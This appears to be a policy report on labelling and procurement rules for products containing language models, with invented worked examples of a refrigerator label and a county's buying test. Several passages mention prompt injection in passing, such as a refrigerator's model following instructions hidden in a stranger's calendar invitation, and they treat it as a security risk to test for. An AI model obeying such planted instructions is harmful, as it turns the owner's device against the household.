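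Buyers also have to notice when a label is missing. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested this kind of inference in a laboratory game in which one player knew a number and could reveal it or say nothing. Players with low numbers often said nothing, and the other players guessed too high, at least until they had regular feedback on their mistakes. Alan Mathios (2000) found that before US law required nutrition labels in 1994, all the low-fat salad dressings in his supermarket data had them, while most of the fattier ones didn't. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once they had to carry a label, which suggests that shoppers hadn't been treating a missing label as a bad sign.

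That is a good argument for making every maker answer the same questions, and for having someone else check the answers.

### Rules in force in December 2026

None of the main European, British or American rules requires a maker to show that its model is useful.

| Rule | Applies from | What a shopper can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50: notice that a person is dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Often nothing, since notice can come after the sale |
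| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of attacks | September 11, 2026 | Nothing directly |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and updates | December 11, 2027 | When support ends |
| UK connected-product rules | April 29, 2024 | The minimum period for security updates |
| US Cyber Trust Mark (voluntary) | Not yet on products | Whether the product passed, and how long support lasts |

Article 50 requires companies that supply interactive AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The EU left this duty in place but postponed part of a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, sound and pictures. It made the change in a regulation published on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and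 deployers* (2026) confirms that systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply. Newer systems had to comply at once. Breaking the marking rule can now cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The marks are meant for software to detect, so they don't help shoppers compare products such as refrigerators.

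The notice that a person is dealing with AI isn't much help to a shopper either, because it can come as late as the first conversation, after the shopper has bought the product. Many appliances won't need to give it at all. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) exempts AI in home appliances if its functions are limited to operating the appliance and helping with it, because users will find it obvious that they are dealing with a machine. The exemption probably covers a washing machine that announces when the laundry will finish, but not a refrigerator that also answers general questions or a robotic pet that closely resembles a live animal.

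A functional label could borrow one idea from the guidelines. The notice "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) is not enough on its own, because a user can't tell from it what the system does or that the other party is artificial. But a maker satisfies Article 50 by making clear that the user isn't talking to a person, and doesn't have to explain what the user gains from the conversation.

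European consumer law requires sellers to describe a product's main characteristics before the sale, and the European Commission thinks these may include the AI in a service such as a subscription chatbot. A refrigerator's main characteristic is cooling, so a chatbot in its door may not count. Sellers may therefore have a weaker duty to mention a model when it contributes less to the product.

### Security law in the EU and the UK

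The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Since September, makers have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. The reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Makers must also inform affected owners.

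Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty applies to products already sold, even after the maker has stopped supporting them, though makers don't have to search their old products for problems. The duty could cover a prompt injection that criminals used against real households. It probably wouldn't have covered the Gemini calendar attacks, because the researchers attacked only their own accounts.

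The rest of the law applies from December 11, 2027, mostly to products that go on the market after that (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). Makers will have to assess security risks, choose secure default settings and limit the attack surface. They must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people normally use the product for less time. They must also state at the time of purchase the month and year when support ends.

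A duty to limit the attack surface probably can't rule out a pointless language model. A regulator can ask whether the maker gave the model more access than it needs for its function, but would find it much harder to argue that the function should not exist. The law could still discourage useless models indirectly, because the maker must assess and document the risks each one brings. A maker that expects to earn only $5 per refrigerator from the label may decide that the extra work isn't worthwhile.

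British law requires less but has been in force longer. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, makers of consumer connected products may not ship them all with the same easily guessed password. They must also publish a way to report security flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Penalties can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The password rule addresses the weakness that let the Mirai malware spread, but a refrigerator can comply with the whole law and still contain a language model that follows instructions in a stranger's calendar invitation.

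### The Cyber Trust Mark

Of these schemes, the US Cyber Trust Mark is the closest to a label that shoppers would see. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, created it as a voluntary scheme for wireless household products. According to the FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), the label combines the mark with a QR code that links to a public registry.

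No product carries the FCC's Cyber Trust Mark yet. The safety-testing company UL Solutions, which was to run the scheme, withdrew in December 2025 during an FCC review of its alleged ties to China, and the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance to replace it in April 2026. On October 27 the FCC asked for comments, due by December 23, on the label's design, how often makers must renew it, and how to handle complaints. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) notes that the security requirements and the methods for testing them are also unsettled. The FCC hopes products will carry the label in 2027.

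Grace Burkard of the ioXt Alliance tells Collins (2026) in *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark* that independent laboratories will test the mobile app and cloud services as well as the device. Those tests may not cover a rented language model, because the FCC's rules, as Wiley quotes them, exclude "external third-party components that are outside the manufacturer's control." If that exclusion applies to a model such as Gemini, a refrigerator could earn the mark without anyone testing the component most likely to follow a stranger's instructions. The FCC could close this gap by requiring laboratories to attack the finished product with the model running, whoever owns the model.

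A committee of interested parties recommended renewing the label every five years, while FCC staff favor three because threats change quickly, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Many language models stay in service for less than three years, so by the renewal date a refrigerator could be running its second untested replacement model. Repeating the relevant tests whenever the model changes would make more sense. The FCC is already considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, security cameras and children's products.

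Makers also have a legal reason to avoid the mark. The FCC declined to give companies that use it protection from lawsuits, so a maker whose certified product is later hacked may have to defend both the product and the claim that it was secure. In the disclosure argument, this risk has the same effect as a higher cost of testing, so some makers of secure products will go without the mark.

### What happened with other labels

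People read labels less than they think. In 2011 Dan Graham and Robert Jeffery tracked the eyes of 203 American adults during a simulated shopping trip. A third said they almost always looked at calories on the nutrition label, but only 9% looked at them for nearly every product.

Labels also affect purchases less in shops than in laboratories. Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2021) put four kinds of nutrition label on 1,266 foods in 60 French supermarkets and found effects that were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. The most effective label, the letter grade Nutri-Score, raised purchases of the healthiest third of foods by 14% but didn't reduce purchases of the least healthy, so the nutritional quality of what people bought improved by only 2.5%. Surveys in which Americans say they will pay more for secure devices are cited in Burkard's interview as a reason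 for makers to join the scheme. The supermarket results are a good reason to discount those surveys.

The accuracy of a label depends on who checks it. Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to declare what data they collect, but it relies on them to fill in the label honestly. Simon Koch and colleagues (2022) opened 1,687 iPhone apps and recorded what data the apps sent. At least 276 of them, or 16%, sent data that was not declared on their labels. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers didn't use the apps after opening them.

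In 2010, government investigators submitted 20 fictitious products to Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, and obtained certification for 15, including an alarm clock that supposedly ran on gasoline. The program has required independent testing since 2011.

The evidence that makers respond to labels is more encouraging. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues (2019) combined 60 studies of food labels and found that labels cut the calories people consumed by 6.6%. Makers reduced sodium in their products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%. Only three studies contributed to the trans fat figure, and makers also faced bad publicity and local bans at the time, so labels weren't the only cause of that reduction. Still, because makers changed their products, even people who never read labels ate less trans fat.

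A maker can also lose customers because of a privacy label. Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang found that weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell 14% after its label appeared, compared with the Android version of the same app. Some of the drop may be due to a pop-up about tracking that Apple introduced a few months later.

The design of a label affects how makers respond. Sébastien Houde's research on American refrigerators found that many models clustered just above the efficiency needed for Energy Star. A pass mark gives makers a reason to reach it but little reason to exceed it. The Cyber Trust Mark is also pass or fail, so it will probably have the same effect. A functional label that shows a measured result would have no single cut-off.

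### What a certifier would have to measure

A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use with a meter, but to measure a language model's usefulness, it has to test the refrigerator with and without the model. It could place the same 200 groceries in two otherwise identical refrigerators, one with the language model and one with the older image recognition, and count how many items each identifies. It could also time volunteers doing common tasks by voice and by touch. The laboratory should report results separately for people who have trouble using buttons, since an average would hide the users who gain most.

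A claim that the model saves households money is much harder to certify than the number of foods it recognizes. Suppose the yearly cost of wasted food has a standard deviation of $400 across households. To have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of $20 a year, a trial would need about 6,300 households with the model and 6,300 without it. Detecting a saving of $100 would take only about 250 in each group. Labels should therefore give the number of foods recognized, which a small laboratory can verify, and leave claims about savings to makers willing to pay for a large trial.

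### A functional label for a refrigerator

A short label for an imaginary refrigerator with a rented model might look like this.

| Language model facts | |
|---|---|
| What it does | Identifies food through the camera and answers spoken questions |
| Test result | Identified 160 of 200 foods; without the model, 90 |
| What works without it | Cooling, alarms, ice, touch controls and a typed shopping list |
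| What leaves your home | A photo whenever the door closes, and speech after the wake word |
| Can you turn it off? | Yes, in Settings; this also stops the photos and recordings |
| When support ends | Security updates: December 2033. Language model: December 2029 |

The support line has two dates because a maker may keep a refrigerator secure long after it stops paying for the model. A buyer who pays $300 extra for food recognition should know that the feature might last three years. An inspector can check the line about data by recording what the refrigerator sends, much as Koch and colleagues did with apps, though the maker may have to help if the data is encrypted.

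For a refrigerator with a useless language model, the test line might read "Identified 90 of 200 foods; without the model, 90." A slogan promoting the model would probably not persuade buyers who saw that result. The maker would have to improve the model, find something else it does well, or remove it. However, makers would choose which task to test, and they would pick the one with the best result. A regulator could limit this by setting one standard task for each type of appliance, but that task might miss a benefit nobody had anticipated.

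If the test costs $50,000 (an invented figure), a maker that sells 100,000 refrigerators pays 50 cents for each. The household in the first refrigerator example lost $178 over ten years by choosing the version with AI. The test would save buyers more than it cost if it helped 281 such households, fewer than 0.3% of buyers, choose the plain version. Testing five successive language models would cost $250,000, and the test would then have to help about 1,400 households. That still seems achievable even if only 9% of refrigerator buyers read the label, the same share that consistently looked at calories, though some of those readers would have chosen the plain version anyway.

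The test would cost small companies the most per unit. A maker that sells 2,000 refrigerators would pay $25 for each one, which could keep a useful product off the market. The maker could instead skip the test and print "not tested" on that line of the label.

Many buyers will ignore the label, especially if they have to scan a QR code to see it. Online shops could show the label beside the price and let people filter for refrigerators that work fully with the language model turned off. Reviewers could use the label too, since they now have to guess how much of a refrigerator's performance comes from the model.

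## Purchasing rules for governments and other large buyers

A large buyer can test a product before paying for it, so it doesn't need a label to learn whether the product's language model is useful. A household has to buy a refrigerator to find out how well it recognizes food. A government department that might buy 20,000 licenses for an AI assistant can ask the seller for 200 on trial, give them to half of a 400-person office, and compare the two halves' work. Even if the trial costs $40,000, that is only $2 for each of the 20,000 licenses. The department can then refuse the assistant or buy it only for the people it helped. It can also negotiate limits on what the seller may change later, while a household can only accept or reject the seller's terms.

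### What American agencies must do

The main American rules are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending. The memorandum, known as M-25-22, covers contracts that agencies have put out to bid or renewed since the end of September 2025. Its main aim is to speed up purchases of AI. When the White House (2025) announced it, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption.

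Some of its requirements still resemble the with-and-without test. Agencies must, as far as practicable, try out what sellers offer. Their contracts must let them regularly check the system's performance on data they choose, and sellers must give them the time and access to do so. Where practicable, agencies should also review whether the system is worth its cost and decide in advance what would make them stop using it.

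The memorandum is weaker on features nobody asked for. Agencies "should consider, where relevant," requiring sellers to notify them before adding new AI features to a system under contract. An agency that considers this and decides against it has complied. Even an agency that requires notice might have no right to refuse a new feature, such as a chatbot in its payroll software.

A bigger gap is the exemption for "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". Agencies have to consider whether the public can readily buy the product and whether it has substantial uses besides AI. Vought cites a word processor that suggests text and corrects grammar, which would probably be exempt. An assistant sold separately probably wouldn't be, because AI is its main purpose. The memorandum therefore helps agencies least with AI added to software they already use.

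### The GSA contract clause

M-25-22 binds only agencies, but the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has written a clause that binds sellers once it is in their contracts. The June 2026 draft of the clause did not cover models embedded in common products, such as word processors, or models that were merely incidental, according to *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026), by the law firm Parker Poe. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, expected disputes over what counted as incidental.

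The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19 and expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not apply if the agency neither requires nor uses the model and the model processes no government data. An office suite with a chatbot that everyone ignores would therefore be exempt. That makes sense for a clause about protecting data, but agencies can still pay for such chatbots.

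Where the clause applies, it overrides the seller's click-through terms. The agency may run its own tests on the system as its staff use it, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. If the contractor finds that a change has made the model less accurate or weakened its guardrails, the contractor must notify the agency within seven days. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days start when the contractor discovers the problem, so the agency may hear about a change only after it has happened.

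GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before adding a new AI supplier, which is closer to what a buyer needs. The final clause is also provisional, because GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations and plans a formal rule later, with another round of public comment.

### Advice in Britain, the EU and Australia

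Elsewhere, guidance on buying AI is mostly voluntary. The British government's AI Playbook, from February 2025, advises officials that AI is sometimes not the best solution to a problem. A procurement note from the same month offers optional questions about a bidder's use of AI. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses in March 2025, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers its own set. These clauses bind a seller only once they are in a signed contract.

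Ordinary procurement law binds public buyers in all these places. It mostly controls how they choose between sellers, so they can run a fair and open competition and still buy something useless.

### What the Copilot trials found

Several governments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot at work. In 2024 Microsoft sold it to organizations as a separate license, so they could give it to only some staff.

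| | British cross-government trial | UK Department for Business and Trade | Australian government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October to December 2024 | October to December 2024 | January to June 2024 |
| Size | 20,000 licenses | 1,000 of those licenses | About 7,600 staff |
| Main evidence | Survey, usage data, focus groups | Diaries, interviews, observed tasks | Surveys, interviews, focus groups |
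| Result | Users estimated they saved 26 minutes a day | No firm evidence of higher productivity | 69% of survey respondents said they worked faster |

The 26-minute figure comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Near the end of the trial, 7,115 people chose a range for the time they saved each day, from under five minutes to over an hour. The researchers averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the top range as 60 minutes. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, and 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

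Only 36% of license holders answered the survey, and they seem to have been keener on Copilot than the rest. Just 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of all license holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who didn't reply saved no time, the average saving would fall to about nine minutes. That figure is surely too low, but the survey data aren't enough to tell by how much. The survey also had no comparison group.

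Microsoft cites the trial as showing that users spent "less time on admin", saving 26 minutes a day, but the Government Digital Service warns readers that the savings are self-reported. The advertising industry's review body had already objected to Microsoft's use of self-reported evidence.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) describes the department's evaluation, which aimed to identify who benefited more than others. The department also watched people do set tasks with and without Copilot. Users summarized reports and wrote emails faster and better than non-users, though the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Few people did these exercises, so the exact differences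 are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that a single productivity average hides the difference between tasks Copilot helped with and tasks it hindered.

The Australian respondents estimated that Copilot saved them up to an hour on tasks such as summarizing and drafting, but only about a third of participants used it every day.

### Why people's estimates and their output can disagree

Someone who gets a draft in ten seconds will remember that, and may forget the 15 minutes spent correcting it. In 2025 the research group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks, randomly choosing whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgment is still a reason for buyers to time the work instead of relying on users' estimates.

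Saving time also doesn't always affect output. Five minutes gained between two meetings may be too short to use, and a report drafted an hour faster won't arrive any sooner if it then waits two weeks for approval. This seems to have happened in a larger experiment, published in 2025, in which researchers at Microsoft and Harvard randomly gave Copilot to some of 7,137 workers at 66 companies. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week after the first three months, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of work people did.

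Output figures can also mislead because they can miss benefits to workers. The workers in that experiment also worked less outside normal hours, which matters to them even if the company produces nothing extra.

All these trials used software from 2024 or early 2025, and the models have improved a lot since, so the 26 minutes and the Excel result aren't reliable forecasts for a buyer in December 2026. The methods are less dated, and a buyer can repeat them with the current version.

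### A buying test

Suppose a software company offers an AI assistant to a county government with 2,000 office staff for $30 per person per month. These figures are invented.

1. Name the task. The county chooses replies to residents' letters, which 300 of its staff write. "Improving productivity" would be too vague to measure.
2. Measure it without the model. A finished letter takes 30 minutes on average, including checking and corrections. Only letters that a second person judges to be accurate count.
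3. Run a comparison. The county picks 200 of the 300 letter writers at random and gives the assistant to half of them for 12 weeks. Their average falls to 26 minutes. The other half's average falls to 29, because the county introduced better templates at the same time. The assistant therefore saves three minutes per letter, not four.
4. Price the licenses and the work around them. Each license costs $360 a year, and each user needs three hours of training at $40 an hour. Security work costs $45,000 a year. It includes checking which files the assistant can open, testing it with planted instructions, and repeating the tests when the model changes.
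5. Set a date for removal. The county buys the assistant for one year, and the licenses end unless a second measurement shows that it is still worth paying for.

Each letter writer finishes 440 letters a year, so three minutes per letter comes to 22 hours, worth $880.

| First year | Licenses for 300 letter writers | Licenses for all 2,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on letters | +$264,000 | +$264,000 |
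| Licenses | −$108,000 | −$720,000 |
| Training | −$36,000 | −$240,000 |
| Security work | −$45,000 | −$45,000 |
| Net result | +$75,000 | −$741,000 |

The county should buy 300 licenses. The right-hand column assumes that the other 1,700 employees gain nothing, which nobody has tested. If some of them have another promising task, the county can run another comparison. If the county had instead surveyed all 2,000 employees and they had all reported saving 26 minutes a day, it would have valued that time at about $7.6 million a year and bought a license for everyone.

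Even the smaller purchase might not recover its cost. With 100 people in each group, and averages that typically differ by eight minutes between people, the true saving could plausibly be between one and five minutes. The county breaks even at just over two minutes in the first year and about 1.7 minutes in the second, when it no longer pays for training, so 1.7 minutes is a sensible threshold for renewal. To measure the saving again, the county could switch the assistant off for a few randomly chosen teams for two weeks.

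The calculation also assumes that the letter writers put all the saved time to good use. If they use only half of it, the county loses $57,000. It should therefore check whether each person finishes more letters, as well as how long each letter takes.

In the British trial, employees with dyslexia and dyspraxia described Copilot as a big help with writing. The county can give such employees licenses, at $480 each for the first year, regardless of the average benefit across all employees.

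### Sellers with more power than the buyer

The test is useful only if the buyer can say no. Many offices depend on Microsoft's programs and file formats, so a county that dislikes a new feature or price may have no alternative. Even the US government has to bargain with its suppliers. Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's draft clause in the summer, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA then softened several terms. For example, it capped what a contractor owes for removing a failed system at 25% of the affected order.

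Zava recommends that private companies copy the structure of the clause but not assume they have GSA's bargaining power. Counties and hospitals can gain some bargaining power by buying together. Vought suggests that buyers comparing bids favor sellers that don't tie one product to another, which only works if more than one seller bids.

### Features that arrive after the contract

A buyer can protect itself against unrequested features with a short contract term that keeps new AI features off until the buyer turns them on, and doesn't raise the price if they stay off. The price condition matters because an agency that only suspends a model may still be paying for it. Sellers can object to maintaining a different product for every customer, but an administrator setting would avoid most of that cost.

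Replacement models are harder to control, because the seller may be renting the model from another company. Under GSA's clause, when that company retires a model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. Zava cites Anthropic's notice to developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire one of its Claude models on November 30. The county's 12-week comparison would take longer than those 61 days. The county could instead keep 100 old letters with approved answers and run the new model on them in an afternoon, which would at least catch a serious decline.

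### The cost of testing and the cost of refusing

The county's trial costs about $33,000: $9,000 for licenses, $12,000 for training, and $12,000 for 300 hours of marking and analysis. That is cheap compared with losing $741,000, but it would pay for more than six years of a feature that costs $5,000 a year. A small buyer would do better to use someone else's results or leave the feature off. Governments can help by publishing their trials, including those that find no gain, in enough detail for others to judge them.

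Waiting six months also costs the county $37,500 if the assistant really is worth $75,000 a year. A short trial can underestimate the value of a tool that people need time to learn. The Government Digital Service found that the professions least familiar with AI saved the least time, although this may be because people who find AI useful become familiar with it sooner.

A decision not to buy should therefore expire, just as a purchase does. A department that still rejects Copilot because of how it performed in Excel in 2024 would be relying on a test of software that no longer exists. The county can repeat its small test on the old letters whenever a much better model comes out, and pay for another full trial only if the results have clearly improved.

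### Whether consumers gain anything

Public purchasing has sometimes changed what everyone can buy. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard, and most new computers soon met it, though makers had other reasons to save power. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found in 2014 that when Californian cities adopted green standards for their own buildings, private developers in those cities also built more green buildings.

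Government purchasing rules are most likely to affect household products when governments and households buy the same things, such as laptops, phones and office software. A maker that has to build a reliable off switch for a ministry can offer it to families at almost no extra cost. Governments buy few refrigerators with cameras and hardly any talking toys, so their contracts give the makers of those products little reason to change.

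Sellers can also treat organizations and households differently. Microsoft sold Copilot to organizations as an optional extra, then built it into its home plans and raised the price. M-25-22 does little to counter this, because the common commercial products it exempts are largely ones that households also use.

Households may benefit more from the results of public trials than from the contracts. Someone running a small business from home can't organize a 200-person trial, but they can read that Copilot helped civil servants with summaries and hindered them in Excel, and ask whether the current version does the same.
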